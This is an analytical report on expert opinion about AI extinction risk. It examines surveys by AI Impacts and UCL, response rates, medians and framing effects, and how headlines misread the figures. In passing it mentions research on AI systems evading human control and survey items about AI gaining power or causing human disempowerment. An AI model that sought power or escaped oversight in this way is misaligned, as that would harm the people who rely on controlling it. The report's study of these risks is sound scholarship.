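# Whether AI safety advocates are independent experts, and how expert opinion on AI extinction risk is measured

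## What is in dispute: expertise, independence and consensus

People who want governments to regulate advanced artificial intelligence (AI) often cite experts who think it could cause human extinction. One text they cite is the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, a single sentence from May 2023 that ranks the danger with pandemics and nuclear war. Many well-known AI scientists signed it. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and accused AI firms of gambling with people's lives. Constantin (2026), in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley*, reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety research team at Anthropic, publicly backed Coxon and put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10 percent. A senior Pentagon official rejected Coxon's warning.

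Opponents answer that the worried experts are few, self-selected or paid to worry. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) asked thousands of AI researchers an open-ended question, and only 3 percent named existential risk as their greatest worry. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, suggested in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that surveys about AI risk attract "people who are keen to have their voices heard".

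People with quite different politics make the third charge. Greenwood (2026), in *Why We Can't Let Enormous Weirdos Regulate AI*, asked readers to imagine a country that ignored its aviation engineers and paid new graduates and drone bloggers to worry about superintelligent dogs flying drones into people. Greenwood's model of good practice is the slow, bureaucratic way the United States actually regulated drones, so the complaint is about who gets funded and listened to. Fortune (2025) reported that David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, calls public distrust of AI manufactured and points to research that traces over $1 billion in funding to a handful of donors.

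In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the blogger Alexander (2026), who sympathises with the advocates, replies that experts with no tie to a big AI company are just as worried as those with one. He cites a 2024 survey in which over half of AI researchers put the chance of extinction or something comparably bad at 10 percent or more. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026), most AI experts see no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to the whole species. A researcher can hold both views, since a danger may be real without being imminent. In much of the dispute, the two sides use the words "expert", "independent" and "consensus" to mean different things.

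### Four groups of experts

AI researchers publish or work in artificial intelligence, whatever they think of its dangers. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* is the latest in a series of surveys of this group since 2016. AI safety researchers mainly study the risks of advanced AI or ways to reduce them. Superforecasters have a proven record of accuracy in short-range forecasting contests, usually on politics and economics. Policy advocates argue for laws or rules before officials or the public, and may also do research.

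Expertise in one of these fields does not bring expertise in another. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with a background in machine learning or AI safety. Sixty-three percent had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. The term refers to the idea that advanced AI systems would pursue certain sub-goals, such as staying switched on, whatever their final goal. The safety researchers knew less than the other participants about some standard machine-learning concepts, but this finding is weak because there were only about ten of them.

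Field, who was funded by an AI safety fellowship, suggests that some scepticism about catastrophic risk comes from not knowing the safety literature. People who knew the concept were somewhat less likely to call the risks overstated (a correlation of −0.23). The same correlation would appear if people who were already worried were more likely to read about it.

Knowing how AI works also doesn't make someone good at predicting where it leads. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, who ran the 2022 and 2023 rounds of the AI Impacts survey, concede in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that their respondents "are experts in AI research, not AI forecasting". Estimating extinction risk draws on both skills, and on some knowledge of how governments and companies behave.

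Many people belong to several groups. Paul Christiano led OpenAI's research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), left to found a nonprofit, and later headed safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In September 2026 he joined OpenAI's board, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Jeffrey Ladish is harder to label. He worked as a security engineer at Anthropic, then founded Palisade Research, which studies how AI systems might evade human control, and he now appears in videos that warn the public. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that he introduces himself as an AI researcher when he talks to strangers in bars and airports. An opponent would call him an advocate, and both labels are accurate.

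### Knowledge and stake

The charge that safety advocates are "not independent experts" conflates whether they know the subject with whether they have a stake in the answer. In this report, a person has independent standing if others in the field recognise their expertise and their livelihood does not depend on the conclusion they argue for.

Hubinger has both knowledge and a stake. His employer was weeks away from a stock market flotation when he posted his estimate, and Axios noted that many people read the post as either a blunder or fear-based marketing. Yann LeCun, who says he is not worried, also has both. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for his part in inventing deep learning, and Alexander points out that he runs an AI company worth $3 billion.

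Superforecasters are close to the reverse case. Most have neither a job that depends on AI nor special training in it. In 2022, a forecasting project asked 88 of them for the chance that AI would drive humanity extinct by 2100. Their median answer was 0.38 percent, compared with 3 percent from the AI experts in the same project, as Grace and colleagues report. Campaign groups outside the field are a less clear example. In *Don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026), the director of the digital rights group Fight for the Future called AI executives self-interested but still urged strict regulation. The group has no product to sell, but campaigning is its livelihood.

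Some people can fairly claim both expertise and independence. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, was not backed by a major AI company when he began warning about the technology in 2023. Geoffrey Hinton, the third winner, left Google that year to speak about the danger. Alexander counts him as unaffiliated, which is accurate only for the period after he resigned. Coxon left Anthropic two months before his shares would have vested and told reporters that he no longer had anything to gain from a higher valuation. Giving up money is good evidence against a financial motive, but it does not show that the person is right. People who have staked their reputation on a warning still have an interest in it after they resign.

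Whether someone has relevant expertise also depends on the claim. Marcus (2026) thinks the extinction scenario is absurd, but in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* he accepts that Coxon can testify to what people at OpenAI and Anthropic believe, having worked there for about three years. He argues that Coxon is speaking outside his expertise on other points. That seems right, and it applies to nearly everyone in the dispute, because showing that one's colleagues think AI could kill us takes different evidence from showing that it could.

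O'Donovan and colleagues recommend scepticism towards anyone who assesses a technology while holding a political or financial stake in it. They base this on a finding in the sociology of technology that the people closest to a technology tend to be less certain about it than people one step away. The inference is weak because the people closest to AI often have the largest stakes in it, but the advice can be justified without this finding.

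A stake can also discourage people from speaking out. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and now warns about its technology, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that many in the safety movement risk being "too cozy with AI companies" to propose measures that would hurt them. Payment does not guarantee agreement, either. The science presenter Hank Green made a paid video with ControlAI, a nonprofit that warns of extinction, but told the same newspaper that he leans towards thinking the idea is silly.

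### What "consensus" can mean

"Experts agree" may mean that experts agree on a probability, agree that a risk is real, or agree on what to do.

Experts do not agree on the probability of an AI catastrophe. Field notes that published estimates range from close to zero (LeCun) to 99 percent (the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy). There is much more agreement that the risk is real. The people who signed the extinction statement endorsed no probability and no particular law, which is part of why so many could sign. In Field's survey, 77 percent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43 percent agreed that such risks are "generally overstated". These figures add up to 120 percent, so if the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth of them held both opinions. The opinions are compatible, since someone may think a danger deserves serious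 work and also think that newspapers exaggerate it.

People who give the same probability of extinction can still disagree about what it means and what to do about it. If two researchers both say 5 percent, one may want a ban while the other accepts the risk for the sake of new medicines. A third might write 5 percent to mean "I don't know" and deny that the figure shows a real risk. Optimists also give estimates this high. Grace and colleagues found that 68 percent of their respondents in 2023 thought good outcomes from very advanced AI were more likely than bad ones, and nearly half of that group still gave at least a 5 percent chance to an extremely bad outcome.

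People who share the fear also disagree about what to do. Coxon and Hubinger both believe that AI could kill everyone, but Coxon resigned and Hubinger stayed. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, 70 percent of respondents wanted society to give AI safety research more priority, but respondents were divided over the speed of AI progress. Asked what pace would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 35 percent chose a slower one, 39 percent a faster one and 27 percent the current one. Opinion may have changed since. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. However, the 2023 question was about optimism, not policy, so the two results do not establish a trend.

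People can support the same action on AI even if they agree little about the risk. The conservative broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader and several labour unions endorsed a shared declaration on AI policy in 2026, with headings such as "Keeping Humans In Charge". The Philadelphia Inquirer observed that these allies do not necessarily share the movement's most extreme fears. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, described a statement in which employees asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI down if that ever becomes necessary. A person could sign it while thinking that slowing AI down will probably never be necessary.

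### Extinction, disempowerment and existential catastrophe

Extinction means no humans are left alive. Disempowerment means people survive but lose control over their own future, for instance because AI systems make the important decisions and nobody can overrule them. Existential catastrophe, a term from philosophy, is the broadest of the three and covers extinction and anything else that permanently ruins humanity's prospects. It would normally include permanent, severe disempowerment, but not a pandemic that killed a billion people if civilisation recovered. "P(doom)", slang for a person's estimate of the danger, usually refers to existential catastrophe, though speakers often leave the outcome vague.

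The question in the AI Impacts surveys is about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", or an "extinction-level outcome" for short. Scientific American described a run of headlines from January 2024 announcing that researchers saw a 5 percent chance of AI wiping out humanity, but someone who expected everyone to survive under the rule of machines could also have answered 5 percent. Christiano distinguishes the two outcomes. He expects that people would permanently lose control of a superintelligence built without better alignment, and says most people "could die" if that happened.

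Lists of famous estimates tend to blur these differences. Axios put Hinton's 10 to 20 percent chance of extinction beside a 25 percent chance, from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of things going "really, really badly". Hubinger's figure covers ten years, while the main AI Impacts question gives no date. Readers therefore can't use these numbers to rank the three men by how worried they are.

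### How to read the survey figures

Suppose five people estimate the chance of an extinction-level outcome at 0, 1, 5, 10 and 50 percent. The median is the middle answer when they are put in order, which is 5 percent. The mean is the sum of the answers (66) divided by five, which is 13.2 percent. Two of the five people, or 40 percent, gave an estimate of at least 10 percent.

Three newspapers could accurately report these five answers as "Typical expert sees 5 percent risk", "Experts put risk at 13 percent on average" and "Four in ten experts see at least a one-in-ten chance of disaster". The mean is so much higher than the median because one person said 50 percent. If that person had said 100, the mean would rise to 23.2 percent and the median would stay at 5. Real survey answers are skewed in the same way. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the median probability given for an extremely bad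 outcome was 5 percent and the mean was 9 percent, while 38 percent of respondents said at least 10 percent.

A survey's sampling frame is the list from which it draws its invitations. No list of all AI researchers exists, so O'Donovan and colleagues compiled one of researchers with papers in an online archive and invited 99,516 of them. The response rate is the share of those invited who take part. The team gives it as 7.6 percent, which counts everyone who started the questionnaire; 5.3 percent finished it.

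A low response rate causes non-response bias if the people who don't answer think differently from those who do. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI society, told Scientific American that he declined the 2023 survey because many of its questions took a "doomer" point of view. Refusals like his leave one kind of opinion underrepresented. Mitchell ignored her invitation because she seldom answers strangers who ask her to do more work, which has no obvious link to views on extinction.

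The five-person example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose those five were the only people out of thirty to reply, a response rate of 17 percent. If the other twenty-five would all have said 0, the true median is 0, the true mean is 2.2 percent, and only 7 percent of the group would say at least 10. If they would all have said 10, the true median is 10 and 90 percent of the group would say at least 10. A researcher cannot tell from the five replies which case is closer to the truth without other information about the people who did not reply.

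Finally, a framing effect is a change in answers caused by how a question is put rather than what it asks. Grace and colleagues asked some researchers how likely machines were to outdo humans at every task by certain dates, and asked others when the likelihood would reach certain levels. The first group's answers put an even chance 34 years away and the second group's put it 17 years away, although the event was the same. The 3 percent who name existential risk as their greatest worry and the 38 percent who give an extremely bad outcome at least a one-in-ten chance were answering different questions, so the gap between those figures is not a framing effect. One person can belong to the 38 percent and still worry most about misinformation.

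## Surveys that ask AI researchers for a probability

The claim that AI researchers see a 5 percent chance of human extinction comes from a series of surveys that the research project AI Impacts, led by Katja Grace, has run since 2016. Grace and colleagues disclose that Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which also fund AI safety work, funded the research for the 2022 and 2023 rounds. Critics of the safety movement object to this kind of funding. It could have influenced which questions the team asked, but it is less likely to have affected the arithmetic, because the team has put the anonymised answers and the full list of questions online.

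### The surveys before 2023

An earlier poll came from the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied threats to human survival. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) noted that some people feared superintelligent AI within a few decades while others treated it as science fiction, and they wanted to know how expert opinion divided. In 2012 and 2013 they sent four groups of experts a short questionnaire asking when machines would reach a high level of general ability, what risks this would bring and how fast AI would progress afterwards. The experts expected superintelligence less than 30 years after machines reached that level.

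The 2016 AI Impacts survey had 352 respondents. In one question, people divided 100 percent among five possible long-run effects of very advanced AI on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example of extremely bad. The median answers were 20 percent for extremely good and 5 percent for extremely bad. AI Impacts repeated the question in 2022 and 2023.

In 2019 Zhang and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published the year before at NeurIPS or ICML, two of the main machine-learning conferences. They invited 2,652 people and 524 took part. Grace and colleagues list the medians: 20 percent for extremely good outcomes, 27 for good on balance, 16 for neutral, 10 for bad on balance and 2 for extremely bad. (These add up to 75. Each person's five answers total 100, but the five medians need not.)

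A sceptic could quote that 2 percent as fairly as an advocate quotes 5 percent. The difference may not mean much, because people tend to give small probabilities as round numbers such as 1, 2, 5 or 10. If many respondents answer 2 and many answer 5, a slightly different mix of respondents can move the median from one to the other even if nobody has changed their mind.

### How the 2023 survey worked

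The 2023 round had the most respondents, and its full account appeared in a journal in October 2025. Grace and colleagues wrote to about 20,000 researchers who had published in the previous year at one of six leading venues: the conferences NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI, and the journal JMLR. In 2022 they had used only NeurIPS and ICML. They offered payment and revealed little about the survey's content before people agreed to take it, so that those with strong views on AI risk would have no special reason to accept. The survey ran from 5 to 24 October 2023 and drew 2,778 participants, which the team counts as 15 percent of those it contacted. Of the participants, 95 percent finished the survey.

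To keep the survey short, Grace and colleagues gave most questions to only some of the respondents, chosen at random. Each person forecast four of 39 technical milestones, for example, so each milestone drew around 250 estimates. According to their January 2024 preprint, they gave a question to more people if it was important or if a larger sample would be especially useful. A percentage that a newspaper attributes to a "survey of 2,778 researchers" may therefore be based on answers from a quarter of them.

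Random assignment also let the team test for framing effects, by giving different versions of a question to different groups.

Several questions concern "high-level machine intelligence", which the team defined as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The team asked respondents to consider whether such machines were feasible and to ignore whether anyone would adopt them. The respondents' combined forecast gave a 50% chance of reaching that point by 2047.

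### The four questions about extinction

All respondents received the question about long-run effects. They had to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist at some point, then divide 100 percent among the same five outcomes as in 2016.

Each respondent also received one of three questions that mentioned extinction directly. About half got a version with no time limit and no particular cause. About a quarter got a version on humans failing to control AI, and the remaining quarter got one with a limit of 100 years. None of the three versions included the assumption that high-level machine intelligence would arrive.

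| Question | Key phrase | Answers | Median | Share giving at least 10 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run effects | "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 2,704 | 5 percent | 38 percent |
| Extinction, no date | "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" | 1,321 | 5 percent | 47 percent |
| Loss of control | "human inability to control future advanced AI systems", leading to the same outcome | 661 | 10 percent | 51 percent |
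| Extinction, 100 years | The same outcome within 100 years | 655 | 5 percent | 41 percent |

The journal article uses "at least" 10 percent in its abstract but "greater than" 10 percent in its results. Only "at least" can be right, because if 51 percent of respondents had given a probability above 10 percent on the loss-of-control question, the median would also be above 10 percent.

The means are further apart than the medians. The mean was 9 percent on the question about long-run effects, while *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean of 16.2 percent on the undated extinction question. This may be because respondents to the first question had to divide 100 percent among five outcomes, which leaves less room for a very high answer.

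Chance may explain some of the gaps in the last column. With 661 answers, it can move a share near 50 percent by about 4 points in either direction. That is enough to explain the difference between 47 and 51 percent, but not the difference between 41 and 51. The high figure for loss of control is odd in any case, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction.

Grace and colleagues think the similar answers might mean that most people who imagined an "extremely bad" outcome were thinking of extinction or disempowerment. That is plausible, though answers that cluster on 5 and 10 percent would look similar even if people were imagining different things. The more useful finding is that a majority gave at least 5 percent on all four questions, so that result does not depend on one particular wording.

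Most respondents who gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 percent chance were optimists, meaning they thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. Optimists made up 68 percent of the sample, and 48 percent of them gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 percent chance. That is about a third of all respondents, and over half of the 58 percent who gave this answer. Among the pessimists, 59 percent gave extremely good outcomes at least a 5 percent chance. Senior and junior researchers gave much the same answers.

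In the Harvard study, the organisers put an adapted version of the undated question to people who had chosen to attend a public event about AI risk. Before the event began, the median answer fell in the band from 40 to 60 percent, and the mean was 50.5 percent. The comparison with the AI Impacts survey is rough, because the event took place over two years later and the wording differed slightly. Still, the AI Impacts respondents look very different from this self-selected audience, though worried people may have been somewhat overrepresented among them.

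Two other results are relevant to why respondents might take extinction seriously. The team described the argument that AI systems doing nearly all research could speed up technological progress more than tenfold within five years. The median respondent gave this argument an even chance of being broadly correct. The team also asked how likely it was that some leading AI systems would have each of eleven traits in 2043. Only one trait, taking actions to gain power, had a median below an even chance. That trait is central to a well-known argument for extinction risk, so a sceptic can fairly point out that researchers considered it less likely than the other ten.

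### What changed between 2016 and 2023

The median probability researchers gave to extremely bad outcomes was 5 percent in 2016, 2022 and 2023. The median for extremely good outcomes fell from 20 percent in 2016 to 10 percent in 2022, and was still 10 percent in 2023.

Between 2022 and 2023, the mean probability respondents gave to extremely bad outcomes fell from 14 to 9 percent, and the share giving at least 10 percent fell from 48 to 38 percent. The drop is too large to be due to chance. The team found that respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML had very similar opinions to the full sample, so the four added venues probably don't explain it. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that almost all the questions were identical in the three rounds, so new wording is also an unlikely explanation.

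The mean fell even though, in the months between the two rounds, OpenAI released ChatGPT and two open letters about the dangers of AI attracted wide publicity. If the publicity had simply frightened researchers, the mean should have risen. Respondents also moved the date by which they saw an even chance of high-level machine intelligence from 2060 to 2047, yet they gave less probability to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes.

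The 2022 figures for the direct questions are less reliable than those from 2023. Only 149 people answered the undated extinction question that year, and 162 answered the one about loss of control. With samples this small, chance can shift a share near 50 percent by about 8 points either way.

### What the same researchers thought about other matters

These researchers were more concerned about some other risks from AI than about extinction. The team asked 1,345 of them how much concern eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. For the spread of false information, 86 percent chose "substantial" or "extreme" concern, and 79 percent did so for the manipulation of public opinion. The figure was 73 percent for dangerous groups using AI to make tools such as engineered viruses, and the same for authoritarian rulers using AI to control people. For worsening inequality, it was 71 percent.

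Among the eleven scenarios, a catastrophe caused by a powerful AI system with badly set goals ranked seventh by extreme concern, and AI systems with the wrong goals gaining power and reducing the human role in decisions ranked tenth. But more than 30 percent of respondents thought each scenario deserved substantial or extreme concern. The order fits what O'Donovan and colleagues found when they asked researchers to name their greatest worry. It doesn't show how likely respondents thought each scenario was, since people may worry about something because it is probable or because it would be terrible.

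The share of respondents who wanted society to give safety research more priority rose from 49 percent in 2016 to 68 percent in 2022 and 70 percent in 2023. The team defined safety research as work aimed mainly at reducing the risks of AI systems rather than making them more capable, which covers far more than extinction. Respondents also did not have to say what should receive less priority.

Respondents showed less concern when asked more specific questions. The team summarised the computer scientist Stuart Russell's concern that an advanced AI system might follow an instruction literally and miss what the person wanted. Fifty-four percent called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57 percent thought it harder than other problems in AI. But respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than those other problems. Advocates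 can therefore cite the survey for the view that the problem is real and difficult, but it offers less support for the view that it is urgent.

Respondents were divided on how fast AI should progress, but few wanted a drastic change, with 5 percent choosing "much slower" and 16 percent "much faster". The team told them to assume that any change would affect all projects equally, which removes the common objection that rivals would race ahead during a slowdown. Even so, only about a third of respondents chose slower progress.

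The result that helps sceptics most is that 55 percent of 671 respondents attributed people's concerns about future risks from AI largely to misunderstandings of AI research. Eleven percent said the concerns were "almost entirely" due to misunderstandings, and 44 percent said "to a large extent". Only 17 percent chose "not much" or "hardly at all". In 2022 the combined figure for the top two answers was 59 percent.

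Grace and colleagues suggest that AI researchers may think the general public misunderstands AI. The question did not specify whose concerns or which risks it meant. A researcher who gave a 10 percent chance of extinction could still think that most public fear comes from films, and one who gave zero could have had the extinction statement in mind. The 55 percent is good evidence that researchers have a low opinion of public debate about AI, but so many of them put the risk at 5 percent or more that it is poor evidence that they reject other researchers' warnings.

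### How headlines misread the figures

The 5 percent is the median probability that researchers gave, not the share of researchers who expect extinction, so the headline "Five percent of experts expect extinction" is false. If all 100 researchers in a survey put the chance of extinction at 5 percent, the median is 5 percent, but none of them expects extinction. If five of them are certain of extinction and the other 95 put the chance at zero, 5 percent of them expect extinction, but the median is zero.

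Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There's a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* correctly presents the figure as a probability, but it treats widely varying answers as one shared estimate and leaves out disempowerment. The article's opening describes the 5 percent as the chance that AI will become uncontrollable and wipe out humanity, but the median answer to the question about loss of control was 10 percent.

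The median prediction was 5 percent for both the undated question and the one limited to 100 years, but IFLScience reported that figure as the mean. The undated question's mean was more than three times as high, so the mistake made researchers look less worried than they were.

People can also exaggerate in the other direction. Alexander, arguing for the advocates, cites a 2024 survey in which over half of AI researchers gave at least a 10 percent chance of extinction or something comparably bad. Of the four questions in the 2023 round, whose preprint appeared in January 2024, only the one about loss of control fits that description, at 51 percent. A writer who wanted to play down the risk could just as accurately cite the 38 percent from the question about long-run effects.

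AI Impacts gives a fairer summary on its blog, where it reports that the median respondent gave extinction or a similar outcome a probability of 5 percent or more, and that between a third and a half of participants gave it 10 percent or more. The headline "Most AI researchers expect AI to turn out well" is also fair if the article includes the number of optimists who saw a serious chance of catastrophe.

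### The 2024 round and the age of the data

AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024. In October 2025, Grace wrote in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods that the results were still "coming soon". AI Impacts has since published them, from 1,580 respondents, under a title that ends "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought", which suggests researchers had again moved their expected dates earlier. On the project's website, AI Impacts calls the 2024 round the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, but its own 2023 round was larger, with 2,778 respondents.

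Sandle reported in November 2026 that a majority favored slowing or stopping frontier development, but that is an opinion about policy, not an estimate of risk. The 5 percent in the headlines still dates from October 2023, and AI has changed a great deal since then. The respondents whose answers produced that figure thought it would take 22 years for AI to have an even chance of proving theorems fit for the top mathematics journals. Their forecast for solving a long-standing open problem of the kind that carries a Millennium Prize was 27 years, Grace and colleagues report.

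Progress since then would not necessarily lead the same people to give a higher chance of extinction. Between 2022 and 2023, their forecast dates moved thirteen years earlier, but their average estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome went down.

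## How the question changes the answer

AI Impacts asks researchers for probabilities, which some social scientists think is a mistake. O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London (UCL) argue that asking for forecasts treats AI researchers as if they had special access to the future, and hides how varied and uncertain their opinions are. In their own survey, they asked an open-ended question instead: "What one thing most worries you about AI?"

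### What researchers say worries them most

The UCL team ran the survey from 20 June to 22 July 2024. It invited people who had posted papers since 2020 in one of four AI-related sections of an online archive, so the sample includes engineers who apply AI and social scientists who study it, as well as people who build it. The team kept 4,260 completed questionnaires, 3,718 of which included an answer to the open question. Seventy-seven percent of respondents worked at universities or research organisations. The first results came out in the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025), and the paper on researchers' worries followed in March 2026.

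Eighty-seven percent of respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, and 9 percent thought the risks were greater. In an official survey of the British public, those figures were 57 and 28 percent. The UCL team also gave respondents a list of possible harms taken from the public survey, and the researchers and the public had the same top three: disinformation, the use of people's data without consent, and cybercrime. Two thirds of the researchers agreed that the people who create AI systems should be responsible for what those systems do.

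Answers to the open question were spread across many worries. Malicious use came first, at 10.6 percent of answers, followed by misuse (9.9), misinformation (8.8) and job losses (7.1). Existential risk came sixteenth, behind hype, at 3.4 percent, or about 126 answers.

### How the team arrived at 3.4 percent

These percentages come from thousands of free-text answers. The team first tried sorting the answers with software but found it unhelpful. One researcher then sorted a tenth of them by hand into 65 categories, which the team discussed and reduced to 51. Each answer could go into up to three categories. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the main coder, Karanam, acknowledges that subjective judgement shaped the categories.

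All the percentages in the team's table add up to about 137, so the average answer went into roughly 1.4 categories. The 3.4 percent is therefore the share of answers that the team thought mentioned existential risk, sometimes alongside another worry. The team counted several related worries separately:

| Category | Share of answers | An example, in short |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment and control | 4.0 percent | People let AI make high-stakes decisions without knowing that it serves their interests |
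| Existential risk | 3.4 percent | Rogue AI takes over and humans go extinct |
| Advanced AI | 2.0 percent | "I think the most interesting one is AGI" |
| Safety | 1.6 percent | AGI is coming and we are not ready |
| Disempowerment | 1.0 percent | Humans lose power as AI systems become more capable |

(AGI is artificial general intelligence, usually taken to mean AI that can match people at most mental work. The UCL team left it undefined.)

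The five rows on the dangers of advanced AI add up to 12 percent, but that sum counts some answers twice, so the true share is between 4 and 12 percent. The overlap is probably small. The team's four categories about how people use AI (malicious use, misuse, overuse and uncritical use) add up to 26.8 percent, and O'Donovan and colleagues report that nearly 25 percent of answers mentioned at least one of them. If the five categories in the table overlap to a similar degree, their combined share is about 11 percent. An advocate could cite the 12 percent sum to claim that the dangers of advanced AI are researchers' greatest worry, ahead of malicious use, but merging the categories about how people use AI in the same way gives a share more than twice as large.

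Eleven percent also overstates how many respondents fear extinction. Someone who worries that a hospital will trust a badly designed system may belong under "alignment and control" without having thought about human extinction. But the AI Impacts surveys count permanent, severe disempowerment as an extinction-level outcome, so some answers in the last row arguably belong with the 3.4 percent. The published categories suggest that about 3 or 4 percent named an extinction-level outcome and perhaps one in ten named something related, though my reading would be wrong if the coders had sorted many answers differently.

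Answers also depended on what respondents expected of the technology. Fifty-one percent agreed that AGI is inevitable and 24 percent disagreed. Existential risk or alignment was the top worry for 5 percent of those who agreed and 1 percent of those who disagreed. Hype was the top worry for 2 percent of those who agreed and 10 percent of those who disagreed. O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to see AI as a normal technology rather than a potential superintelligence. That fits the list of worries, but less well with half the sample calling AGI inevitable.

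### Why 3 percent and 5 percent can both be true

The UCL question measures which worry comes to mind first, so extinction could score zero even if every researcher ranked it a close second to misinformation. Similarly, few homeowners would name fire as their greatest worry about their house, though most insure against it. A probability question has the opposite weakness, because someone who rarely thinks about extinction can still put its chance at 5 percent.

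The UCL survey is therefore good evidence against any claim that extinction is AI researchers' biggest worry. But it provides little evidence that they dismiss the danger, because the team did not ask the other 97 percent whether they thought extinction was possible.

### Surveys that ask for agreement

Other teams have asked researchers whether they agree with a statement. In 2022, Michael and colleagues surveyed people who had published at computational linguistics conferences, where much of the research on language models appears. Grace and colleagues report that 327 took part. Thirty-six percent agreed it was plausible that decisions made by AI could cause a catastrophe this century "at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war", and 64 percent disagreed.

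The word "plausible" is ambiguous. A researcher who puts the chance of such a catastrophe at 3 percent might agree, because 3 percent is alarming for something as bad as a nuclear war, or disagree, because it probably won't happen. The statement also excludes a terrorist who uses AI to design a virus, since the terrorist would make the decision. And a nuclear war might leave most of humanity alive, so agreeing does not imply a view on extinction. If respondents took "plausible" to mean a chance of about one in ten, the result would resemble that of the AI Impacts survey, in which 41 percent put the chance of an extinction-level outcome within 100 years at one in ten or higher. But the statement gave no number, so the resemblance may be a coincidence.

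O'Donovan and colleagues describe a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the society that Dietterich once led. Seventy-six percent thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. Someone who holds this opinion about engineering may still think that AGI would be dangerous if it were built another way. Seventy-seven percent prioritized AI systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit over the direct pursuit of AGI. That shows caution, although the word "acceptable" makes the first option hard to reject.

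In 2025 the Pew Research Center compared the American public with 1,013 people it classed as AI experts. The experts were more optimistic about the technology, but both groups wanted more regulation. Grace and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 216 computer science professors, in which 72 percent were optimistic about where AI will end up and 17 percent were pessimistic.

Bao and colleagues (2025) let people express both hope and worry about AI. They surveyed 2,352 AI scientists and grouped them statistically by their pattern of answers. The largest group, 41 percent of the scientists, saw both high risks and high benefits, compared with 21 percent of the public. Another 21 percent of the scientists were simply positive, compared with 4 percent of the public, while about 10 percent of the scientists and 25 percent of the public were sceptical. A question that forced people to pick a side would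 have split the largest group of scientists more or less arbitrarily.

### A poll about timing

In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni polled AAAI fellows about when superintelligence would arrive. He concluded from their answers that experts did not see it as a threat, and MIT Technology Review published his article as *No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity*. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Etzioni had not asked the fellows about a threat.

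They were right that expecting a dangerous technology in forty years is not the same as calling it safe. Dafoe had a stake in the argument as a co-author of the 2016 AI Impacts survey, which did ask about bad outcomes, but that does not make the objection wrong. It is easy to misread the 76 percent figure in the AAAI survey in the same way.

Respondents to AI Impacts' 2023 survey expected advanced AI sooner than respondents in 2022 did, but they were no more worried. Advocates may nevertheless treat forecasts that advanced AI will arrive sooner as evidence of greater danger.

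### A part that came out larger than the whole

Dietterich told Scientific American that some AI Impacts questions required respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence would be built, which not every researcher accepts. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the 2023 survey and regretted it. He complained that the questions encouraged speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen.

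Comparing the different versions of the AI Impacts questions gives a rough check of both complaints. The question that contained the assumption had the smallest share of people giving at least a 10 percent chance, which suggests that the assumption did not inflate the answers. The check is imperfect because respondents to that question also had to divide 100 percent among five outcomes.

Van Erven's complaint suggests that people would give lower estimates if they had to consider a particular mechanism. One version of the question named a cause, "human inability to control future advanced AI systems", though it gave no details. Its median was 10 percent, compared with 5 percent for the version that asked about "future AI advances" in general.

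A consistent person could not give the specific outcome a higher probability than the general one, because every case in which humans lose control of AI and die out as a result is also a case in which AI advances cause human extinction. Each respondent saw only one version of the question, so none contradicted themselves, but the two groups' median answers are inconsistent with each other.

The difference is smaller than the doubling suggests, because so many people answer in round numbers. If two in every hundred people had answered 5 instead of 10 on the loss-of-control question, both medians would have been 5. Chance could explain the difference, although AI Impacts got the same two medians from smaller groups in 2022. Another explanation is that naming a cause makes a disaster seem more likely by making it easier to imagine.

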